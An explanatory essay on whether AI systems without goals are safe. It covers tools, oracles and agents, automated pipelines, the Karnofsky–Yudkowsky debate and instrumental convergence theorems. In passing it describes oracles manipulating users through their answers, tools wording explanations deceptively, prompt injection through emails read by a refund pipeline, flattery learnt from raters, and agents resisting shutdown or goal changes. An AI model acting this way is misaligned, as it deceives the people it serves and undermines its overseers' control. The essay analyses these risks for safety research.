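# Risk from non-agentic AI systems: the tool versus agent distinction and automated pipelines

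## What tools, agents and automated pipelines are

A non-agentic AI system produces an output when asked and has no goals of its own. Route planners and spam filters are examples. Much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI concerns agents, which pursue goals, because a capable system with a goal might resist being changed or switched off. Some researchers have concluded that developers should build systems without goals to avoid most of the danger. Others reply that such systems can still do serious harm, through their outputs or through the software and people that act on those outputs, and that goal-seeking can re-emerge. The disagreement depends on a few distinctions, most of them about what surrounds a model and who reads its output.

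### Models, scaffolds and pipelines

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the main case today. Training fixes a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. Given some text (the prompt), a computer uses these parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Nothing then runs until the next prompt, and answering doesn't change the parameters.

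Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because the software around the model resends the whole conversation with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to the Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless" for this reason. A developer can also add lines to the history that Claude never wrote, present them as Claude's, and the model will continue from them. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for five minutes after the last request, but the model still does nothing between messages.

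A scaffold is the ordinary code around a model that calls it, passes on its outputs and may give it access to other software. According to *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a scaffold is usually a simple program that writes prompts automatically and converts the replies into a format that a browser or code interpreter can use. In 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped chat models in such code and gave them goals instead of questions. These systems got stuck far more often than they succeeded, but Toner and colleagues saw them as proof that the gap between writing text and taking actions may be much smaller than people had assumed.

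The same model can be used in different arrangements. In a chat window, a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. In a fixed pipeline, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance, and the model carries out one or more of them. In an agent loop, the model's output determines the next step, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes pipelines, which it calls workflows, from agents by whether the code or the model determines the sequence of steps. An automated pipeline is a chain of programs in which one step's output triggers the next step without a person checking it.

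A shop that gets more email than its staff can read might use a model to give each email a single label, such as "refund", "delivery" or "other". If the label is "refund", a short script pays back the price of the order; otherwise it forwards the email to a member of staff. Anthropic lists a similar system among the standard uses of language models, one that sorts customer queries, including refund requests, into different downstream processes. The model only produces labels and has no goal of giving money away. But if it labels the email "I don't want a refund, I just want the missing screws" as "refund", the script will still pay the customer.

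NVIDIA's security framework, *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, grades such arrangements by how well a designer can trace the possible paths in advance. Level 0 is a single model call, and level 1 is a fixed chain of calls. At level 2, the model's output selects among branches that the designer can still list, which is roughly where the refund system belongs. At level 3, the system can loop, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools a system can use rather than to its level. An agent loop with no sensitive tools may be fairly safe, and so may a simple chain with a sensitive tool, provided untrusted input cannot reach it. The refund system is risky by this standard because it handles money and takes its input from strangers.

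### Tools, oracles and agents

A tool AI computes an answer or plan and shows it to a person, without carrying it out. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, his example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user.

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Authors differ on whether it has a goal, which has caused much confusion. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define it by its behaviour, as a system that does not act in the world except by answering. Armstrong and O'Rourke, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), treat it as an agent that its designers have confined to answering, and say that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of the answers. Other designs assume no goal, including the Scientist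 AI, a proposed system built around neutral estimates of probability. An argument about oracles with goals may not hold for oracles without them.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and adjusts them as the world responds. This term is used loosely too, and one paper is titled *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, emphasises that an agent works in a closed loop, revising its behaviour as observations come in, which a single model call or a fixed script does not do. By that standard the refund system is not an agent, since it could pay the same wrong refund every day for as long as the emails kept coming.

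### Agency comes in degrees

Few real systems are clearly either tools or agents. LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, therefore treats agency as a matter of degree with three components. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains these components with examples.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its steering towards an outcome. As a sign of it, Fornasiere and colleagues look for a preference between outcomes that are otherwise equal. A chess engine has such a preference, for winning over losing. A classifier rewarded in training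 only for accurate probabilities has none, but it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight.

That is a strict criterion. Many spam filters would count as slightly goal-directed, because engineers commonly tune them to let some spam through rather than lose a genuine message. People don't worry about this because the filters can do very little and contain very little knowledge.

On this account, a language model trained only to predict human text also has no preference about the world. Goal-directedness can come from instruction tuning (further training on examples of following requests), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a scaffold. Developers typically put chat models through both kinds of training, so these models are more goal-directed than one trained only to predict text.

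*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the LawZero programme, claims that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers of an AI that escapes human control, so eliminating any one would deal with most of that risk. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that eliminating one substantially reduces the risk. Both claims rest on reasoning about what agency is, without measurements, and both concern loss of control. They don't cover the wrong refund, where money leaves the account even though the labeller has almost no goal-directedness. The labeller's affordances also depend on what it is connected to, so linking its label to a payment system increases them without changing any of its parameters.

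Other authors divide the scale differently. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides it into the complexity of the goal and environment, adaptability, and the ability to work without supervision. Toner and colleagues' list includes direct action, so a chatbot that advises a human hacker ranks well below a system that carries out the break-in.

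### A test for agency

Such scales help to compare systems, but they don't provide an experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides one by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for turning situations into actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would set different ones if it learnt that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

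Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap, and the mouse learns over repeated trials to go left. Kenton and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram as an arrow from the rule that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. They then identify the mouse's goal by cutting connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that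 position was only a means of getting the cheese.

They apply the test to a thermostat. If the heater is rewired to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test and is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the frozen policy generally fails, but the training process that produced it passes.

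A spam filter is much like the thermostat. If the mail program started putting flagged messages at the top of the inbox instead of in the junk folder, the filter would still flag the same messages. Retraining it on the same examples would not change this, because their labels record whether each message was spam, not where it went, so only the engineers would respond to the change.

It is less clear whether a chatbot passes the test. Its frozen parameters suggest that it fails, but the test allows the experimenter to tell the system about the change, as one would tell a person, and a chatbot can take in that information through its prompt. If the experimenter tells a capable model that a faulty screen swaps every "yes" and "no", and asks it to make sure the reader gets the right message, it will probably swap its answers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et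 al., 2025), which builds on the same definition, calls this contextual adaptation and ranks it lowest of three grades, below systems that update their own parameters and well below people, who can throw out a whole strategy.

A coding agent passes this test more clearly, at least within one run. If the command that used to save a file begins to discard it, the next check fails, the loop adds the error message to the prompt, and the model tries something else without anyone telling it about the change. If the same model were called only once, it would never receive the error message and so could not respond to it.

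All these verdicts depend on where the experimenter draws the boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result is relative to the variables in the causal model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that one must first choose what belongs to the system, what causes its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting, and they consider these choices arbitrary. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

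This matters less than it might seem for questions about harm, because an investigator can draw the boundary wide enough to include whatever causes the harm, and can try several boundaries. The refund labeller fails the test both alone and together with its script, but the system passes if it also includes the managers who rewrite both when losses mount. The practical obstacle is probably worse. The experiment requires somebody to change how the world responds to the system and then let the system detect the change, which is easy in a simulation but seldom possible with a product in use.

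### Intrinsic goals and assigned tasks

A coding agent that passes the test is usually still working on a task that a user gave it for a single request. An intrinsic goal, by contrast, is an outcome that the system itself steers towards. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. One would expect a task to end when the user withdraws it, and an intrinsic goal to show up across unrelated requests and possibly persist after the system is told to drop it. Models that learn from human writing blur this distinction, because people write with purposes and a model that imitates them may act on a purpose that was not in the prompt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses this problem at some length.

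Researchers worry about intrinsic goals largely because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, LessWrong's *Oracle AI* notes that even an oracle whose goal is to answer correctly could have reason to acquire more computing power.

### How a system without goals might cause harm

The output of a non-agentic system may be dangerous in itself. A system needs no goal to design a biological weapon on request, and a plan for a harmless purpose may have side effects that the user never thought to ask about. Predictions are also risky because people react to them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for giving the answer most likely to come true may word its answer in a way that makes it come true.

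When a program acts on an AI model's output, a small error of reasoning or reading can turn into an external action, where in a chat window it would have remained a wrong sentence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "action amplification". Attackers can also exploit the model's link to other programs. Instructions hidden in a text can make a chatbot print something misleading, but in a system with tools they can cause it to run unauthorised code or leak data, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). If the system reads a shop's email, anybody can send it such a text.

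A person may act on the output. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that this is the only way an oracle can influence the world. The person can refuse to act, but this is a safeguard only to the extent that they check the output. A clerk who approved every "refund" label without opening the email would lose the shop as much money as the script does.

Goal-seeking may also arise unintentionally, either inside the model during training or around the model afterwards. The second can happen without any change to the model. For example, a user can ask a pure predictor what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. This loop pursues the goal, even though each call to the predictor only answers a question. Kenton and colleagues found a less obvious case in a proposal for recommendation software.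 Its designers had the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, to remove the incentive to shift users' opinions. But if that user model is built from past click data, the system's choices still depend on how recommendations change people's opinions, so by the test it is steering them.

Each of these risks calls for different evidence. Researchers have to rely mostly on theory to assess dangerous plans and predictions that alter events, because the feared cases involve systems more capable than any they can study. A mathematical proof can rule out certain goals arising in training if the system meets the proof's assumptions, but it cannot cover a scaffold that somebody adds later. Experiments on language models test for goal-seeking inside the model. Accident reports show that programs acting on AI outputs do cause harm, but not how often, because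 nobody counts the pipelines that ran without trouble. Studies of human reviewers measure how much protection human review provides, and usage data show how often people build a loop around a tool themselves.

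## The argument that AI without goals is safer, and the first replies

The best-known case for building AI without goals comes from a charity review. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

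The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to act to maximize the score. It thought nobody would be able to stop such a system, so it wanted to work out a "Friendly" utility function before anyone built one. Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He proposed an AGI without a utility function, so that there would be none to get wrong.

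### From Google Maps to AGI

Google Maps compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky accepted that the program, like any behaviour, could be described as maximising something. But no single quantity drives it, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody into taking a route.

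Karnofsky then argued more generally that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can make the software display the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky observed that they can do this with nearly all existing software, and he saw no reason to expect AGI to be different. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its top candidates with a score for each.

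Experience with existing software supports the claim that the two steps can be separated. It is weaker evidence that the display of an AGI's calculation would be honest, or that a person could understand it. Most of the replies attack those two assumptions.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute had never argued for its premise. The work it cited on oracles assumed an agent locked in a box, and a much-cited 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro included having goals in its definition of AI. The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the closest thing to an argument he could find, an earlier passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute. Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Karnofsky replied that this ignored ordinary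 software, which already finds good answers among many bad ones while running as a tool.

### The pseudocode

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute. They discussed a "Google Maps AGI", which Karnofsky wrote out as a short program (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

| Line of the program | What it does |
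|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` | Turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this step would understand a speaker as well as a person does. |
| `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {` | Goes through a fixed list of actions, one at a time. |
| `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` | Predicts the result of the action from a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process. |
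| `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` | Scores the predicted result. |
| `if ($utility > $leading_utility) { $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; } }` | Stores the action and its score if it beats the best so far, then moves on to the next action. |
| `report($leading_action);` | Displays the winner, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions. |

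Suppose a user wants the fastest way to the airport and the list holds three routes, which take 50, 35 and 40 minutes. If the score is minus the number of minutes, the loop stores the 50-minute route, replaces it with the 35-minute one, rejects the 40-minute one and reports the stored route. A programmer could turn this tool into an agent just by replacing `report` with an instruction to drive the car. The program would be the same for a request such as "cure this disease", but the list of actions would be astronomically long.

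Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function needed to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn chose the prediction function, because a system able to predict almost anything might do damage while working out the answer, for example by turning the planet into computing hardware to solve a hard mathematical problem. He later added that the two of them had simply defined the program as an AGI, so any problem could be hidden inside this function. Karnofsky answered that prediction is a calculation on stored data, and that people can think through an action without performing it. The program as written has no outside effects except through its last line, but it doesn't specify how the prediction works.

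Tallinn's other objection was that anyone could connect the tool to a short "master" program. He imagined one that repeatedly queries the tool for which data packets to send to the internet to remove as much oxygen as possible from the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky, the main advocate of tool AI, conceded that such a loop would probably turn the tool into an agent. He also called the tool "enormously dangerous" without any loop, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and a greedy user might want to control the world. But he claimed that a catastrophe would require a person to choose to misuse the tool, and he considered it safe with a well-intentioned user who let other people impose checks.

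The two men ended up disagreeing about probabilities. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as more than 99 per cent confidence that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent, mainly because so many things had to be true at once.

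### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

By 2012 Karnofsky had heard three objections often enough to answer them in his post. One of them was that AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims, and argued that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or stop at a set level of intelligence, and the result would be another tool. This answer works if programmers control the rounds of improvement and can tell what they produce, but Karnofsky gave no method for checking that the final program was still a tool. He also argued in the emails that a program able to improve its own general intelligence would probably already be clever enough to design superweapons or cure diseases, so its owner would have little need to let it rewrite itself.

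Another objection was that a system has to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky's program takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can display a proposal to collect some, with reasons, and people can later let it skip review for kinds of request that have proved safe. This answers the objection for a single calculation, but over time the system gains permission to act on its own for one kind of request after another. This is roughly how a tool would become an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

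Finally, people in a race for power might prefer agents because they are faster. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to launch an untested AGI would not install a Friendly utility function either, so security measures were needed to prevent such launches. That is a good argument against the institute's programme, but it is no reason to think that people would keep using AI only as a tool.

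### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. He accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but said it was not an obvious one, since neither the founders of AI research nor its leading textbook had proposed it. He also argued that the institute's work would still be necessary with such a tool, because "Just make suggestions - don't do anything!" was only an English sentence, and somebody still had to turn it into mathematics that produced the intended behavior.

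He found four components in Karnofsky's program that he called "magical", by which he meant that nobody had explained how they worked.

The program has to understand what the user wants. Karnofsky had assumed human-quality understanding, which was an unsolved problem in 2012. A route planner avoids this problem because its designers have already decided that users want to arrive soon, but a request to "reduce suffering" leaves far more to interpretation.

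A tool AI also needs a model of the world good enough to predict the consequences of any action. Karnofsky expected engineers to work out how people make predictions and run the same method on better hardware. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed how people get their best results, and used Rubik's Cube as his example. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. People could not have found those solutions by thinking faster in their usual way. They had to study the structure of the problem and invent a new method, so a tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs.

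The planner is missing too, because no computer can try every action. Even Google Maps can't try every route. Yudkowsky said he would build it with A* search, a standard method that first extends whichever partial route looks most promising, or with a faster variant that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. The result then depends partly on the user's goal and partly on which answers the method finds easily. This might add a few minutes to a drive, but when the task is to plan a cure for a disease, a property of the algorithm that the user has never heard of could determine which of many very different plans the user sees.

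The last component is the explanation. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the basis for that move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky imagined a tool reporting that a certain DNA sequence would make a protein that cures cancer, when nobody could confirm even that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the designers would be tempted to make users' understanding of the plan part of the goal.

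Karnofsky defended the display in the comments, where he and Yudkowsky discussed AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI's beliefs could not simply be displayed, because it predicts its sensory input by combining a vast number of programs, any of which might represent the world in terms of atoms, giant paperclips or something nobody would recognise. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't work the way its users think either, yet its designers built an interface that makes its results clear. Yudkowsky answered with the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 different algorithms, and its predictions were much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers could see why it recommended a film, but neither man had looked into it.

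### Explanations chosen for their effect

An explanation is also an action if the program chooses it based on its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky gave an example from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It has correctly predicted that the patient will then commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report true.

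The example works only if the program scores its own message by its effects and uses a scoring rule that ignores whether the patient survives. The human-quality understanding in Karnofsky's first line would presumably prevent the second fault. Yudkowsky's point was that other scoring rules fail in other ways, not that this exact failure would happen. If the program scores only how good the outcome is, it may state something false that leads the user to a good result. If it scores the user's happiness, it may persuade the user to take drugs.

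Whether any of this applies to Karnofsky's program depends on what its prediction function estimates. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that this could be either what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program displayed it. Suppose treatment A works 90 per cent of the time but is so unpleasant that only 10 per cent of patients would take it if advised to, while treatment B works 30 per cent of the time and 90 per cent would take it. A program that estimates the effect of carrying out the treatment picks A, by 0.90 to 0.30. A program that estimates the effect of displaying the advice picks B, by 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9) to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). If the second program can also choose its wording, it may find a description of A that hides the side effects and raises uptake to 80 per cent. It would then choose that description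 because it scores 0.72, even though the program has no goal of deceiving anyone.

Karnofsky's program scores actions before it reports anything, so as written it makes the first kind of estimate. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that this only moves the difficulty into the program's last line, which produces the summary for users. A powerful plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician and typing certain commands, rather than a plain instruction like "kill everyone" or "cure everyone". Users would therefore depend on the summary to know what the plan would lead to. If the designers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, the program could choose a plan that ends by rewiring people's minds so that they agree. Asking people to compare summaries of such plans wouldn't work either, because they wouldn't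 know what the summaries left out. Armstrong suggested training on toy problems and spot checks, which he considered better than nothing but weak security.

Armstrong also argued that a tool would favour plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late, since a plan that its users abandon halfway achieves nothing. This again assumes that the program predicts how users will respond to its plans. A commenter replied that a tool need only report correctly which plans score highest, and need not choose its reports to bring about a high score. I think this answers the claim about plans people would not want to stop, but not the one about summaries, because somebody still has to decide what to leave out of an explanation that would otherwise run to billions of lines.

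### Software that acts without asking

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that nearly all software worked as a partner to people, making predictions and suggestions. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that interacts directly with users. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for a person's approval. In each case, the drawbacks of asking a person would outweigh the benefit of their advice.

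These examples refute the claim that software usually runs as a tool, but not the claim that it could. An engineer can make a trading program print its orders instead of placing them, but the orders would be worthless by the time anybody read them. Separating calculation from execution is easy in code, but in many uses it removes the reason for having the program.

### Bostrom on oracles and searches

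The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered both oracles and tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought an oracle would be easier to make safe than an AI that acts freely, since its designers could confine it and give it a simpler goal. But an oracle with the goal of being accurate across all the questions it will ever receive would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones. Bostrom suggested giving it the goal of answering a single question, after which it shuts down and the operators reset it for the next.

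He also proposed precautions for using an untrusted oracle that has goals. Operators could ask for mathematical proofs, which are hard to find but easy to check. They could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate and accept an answer only if all of them agree, because to deceive the operators the oracles would all have to pick the same lie out of many. Checking a few answers at random would work against honest mistakes, but a deceptive oracle could lie whenever it did not expect a check.

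None of them limits what people do with correct answers. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for achieving whatever a more active AI would have achieved, or even write the code for such an AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, makes the more general point that whoever can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI.

Bostrom was more sceptical about tools. He noted that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that the only reason this has never threatened humanity is that the software is weak. He granted that such software also has no goal of taking over the world, but he worried about how anyone would build a much more capable program of that type. When programmers don't know how to solve a problem, they can write a test for success and have the computer search for a solution that passes. A strong enough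 search can return solutions that its users did not foresee and would not have wanted.

Bostrom gave real examples from evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. One search had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, without a capacitor, a component that engineers considered indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. In another case, biologists bred flour beetles for small populations. The beetles became less fertile, as one might expect, but also more cannibalistic. Both results met the criterion used to select them. Bostrom argued that if a user follows a tool's plan, an unwanted solution does the same damage as if the AI had carried it out itself.

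The circuits show that search needs no goals to exploit whatever a test leaves out. Engineers were also able to examine an odd result and work out what had happened, which might be impossible with a plan from a system much cleverer than they are. The claim that successful plans are dangerous in general, whoever produces them, is a separate theoretical one.

Bostrom also worried that the search itself could be dangerous. A sophisticated program might plan how to search, and the best plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. The plan would cause harm only if something carried it out. Karnofsky's loop has no instruction that could do so, but a program that manages its own computing resources might have one. Bostrom concluded that it may be better to build an agent deliberately, with its values separate from its beliefs, so that programmers at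 least know where to look for its goals.

### Which tools the objections apply to

Several of these objections apply to any tool, however simple. Without any deception, a tool can misread a request, give an answer that nobody can check, help a malicious user or pass its output to a program that acts on it. The refund labeller can do most of these things with a single word.

The objection about unforeseen solutions applies only to programs that search over plans. A weather model may be badly wrong, but it doesn't choose its forecast by scoring millions of candidates. Suppose one plan in a million has a disastrous flaw that the scoring rule misses, and that the same flaw gives it a higher score than any sound plan. A program that compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a plan. A program that compares ten million will include about ten of them on average, and will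 almost certainly report one. A good safety record with short lists is therefore little evidence that the same code is safe with long ones.

A program that searches for good outputs manipulates people only if it also predicts how they will respond and uses that prediction to choose its output. A tool that models consumers to forecast sales predicts their behavior but doesn't choose its forecast for its effect on them. Yudkowsky's patient and Armstrong's seductive plans are examples of manipulation, so designers could avoid them by keeping the reader's reaction out of the score used to choose outputs. But a tool with very complicated answers needs some standard for a clear explanation, and the reader's reaction is the easiest one to measure.

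### What language models changed

Everyone in this dispute imagined a program with identifiable parts, such as a list of actions, a predictor and a scoring rule. Language models have no such identifiable parts. When asked for a plan, a model writes one based on what it has learnt about plans from text. It doesn't have to compare the plan with alternatives, and no line of its code stores a score for the plan.

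Developers later trained large networks to predict text, without understanding in detail what the networks had learnt. Neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn had expected this. Karnofsky thought people would have to understand general intelligence before they could program it, because learning it by trial and error would require a perfect simulation of the world. Tallinn thought it more likely that early versions of a program would help write the later ones.

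Language models made one of Yudkowsky's missing components much less mysterious, because they usually interpret requests correctly, including much that the user leaves unsaid. Few would interpret a question about the cheapest cure as permission to let the patient die. Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution has also held up, since a model produces only text and the scaffold determines whether that text leads to any action.

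Karnofsky's expectation that a tool would show the calculation behind its recommendation, with scores for the alternatives, has held up less well. A language model can explain its plan, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the plan. People can inspect the model's parameters, but these are billions of numbers, closer to Yudkowsky's picture of AIXI than to a route drawn on a map. Bostrom's advice to build agents with a known place for their values has the same problem, because an agent built from a language model has no such place.

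The older objections can also apply to training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. This selects answers for their effect on a reader, as Yudkowsky feared, although it happens during training and the reader is a paid rater. As a familiar result, models tend to agree with users and flatter them. When developers instead reward a model for passing an automatic test, such as a check that its code runs correctly, they are doing what Bostrom described, and the model may learn to pass the test in ways they did not intend.

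A developer can rebuild Karnofsky's loop by having a model write a thousand plans, predict the outcome of each, score the predictions and display the highest-scoring plan. The objections to searching over plans apply to this whole system, even if the model was trained only to predict text.

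## Theory on whether instrumental convergence needs an agent

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, does not seem to apply to a system without goals. But some researchers think the danger lies in the plans themselves, and that a tool asked how to do something hard enough would probably produce a deadly plan even if the tool had no goals. For years people used one name for both claims, though they rest on different assumptions and only the claim about plans applies directly to tools.

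### What Omohundro and Bostrom assumed

The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that a system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In the paper's summary he attributes them to advanced systems of any design, but his argument starts with systems that seek goals, and the drives would have no purpose without a goal.

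Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and its usual wording. The thesis holds that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose goal concerns the future can often do more for that goal by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then no longer work towards its current one. Bostrom also suggested that agents would seek better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive", and pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people find it a useful way to stay out of trouble.

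Each of these reasons depends on a goal, and usually on one that lasts. An agent whose only goal is to answer the present question has much less reason to care about being switched off tomorrow, which is the logic behind Bostrom's later proposal for an oracle that answers one question and shuts down. A spam filter lacks even a short-lived goal like this. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and he did not claim that such skill produces a goal. Proponents still state the thesis as a claim about systems with goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares AIs to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel.

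### Two doors and three outcomes

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics. A small example shows the main idea. One door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a room where an agent can choose between B and C. Nobody knows how the agent ranks the three outcomes. Of the six possible strict rankings, two put A first and four put B or C first, so an agent that always picks its favourite takes the second door under two thirds of the rankings. If A means being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid it under those same rankings. With nine outcomes behind the second door, the share would rise to nine tenths.

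The theorems cover any world with a finite number of states, each of which gives the agent some reward. Turner and colleagues swap rewards between states instead of listing rankings. Suppose A is worth 3, B is worth 1 and C is worth nothing. The agent takes the first door to get A, but if the rewards of A and B are swapped, it takes the second door to get B. The same swap turns every set of rewards that favours the first door into one that favours the second. But some sets that favour the second door still do so after the swap, for example when A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 3. The second door is therefore favoured at least as often as the first.

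*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the general result. If the futures open to an agent in one position include a relabelled copy of those open to it in another, the first position has at least as much "power" as the second under most ways of permuting the rewards. Power here means roughly the reward an agent could expect from a position if it acted as well as possible from there, averaged over the uncertainty about the rewards. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, which is the narrowest possible set of futures.

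The original theorems assume that the agent is optimal, meaning that it follows the course of action that brings the most reward over time. Turner later extended the results to less perfect agents, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome. But the system's choice must still depend on the goal, so that changing which outcomes are valuable tends to change what the system does. A program that tosses a coin doesn't meet this condition, because it takes the second door half the time however many rooms are behind it, and neither does a program that always takes the left door whatever the rewards are.

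Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Dangerous plans without a planner

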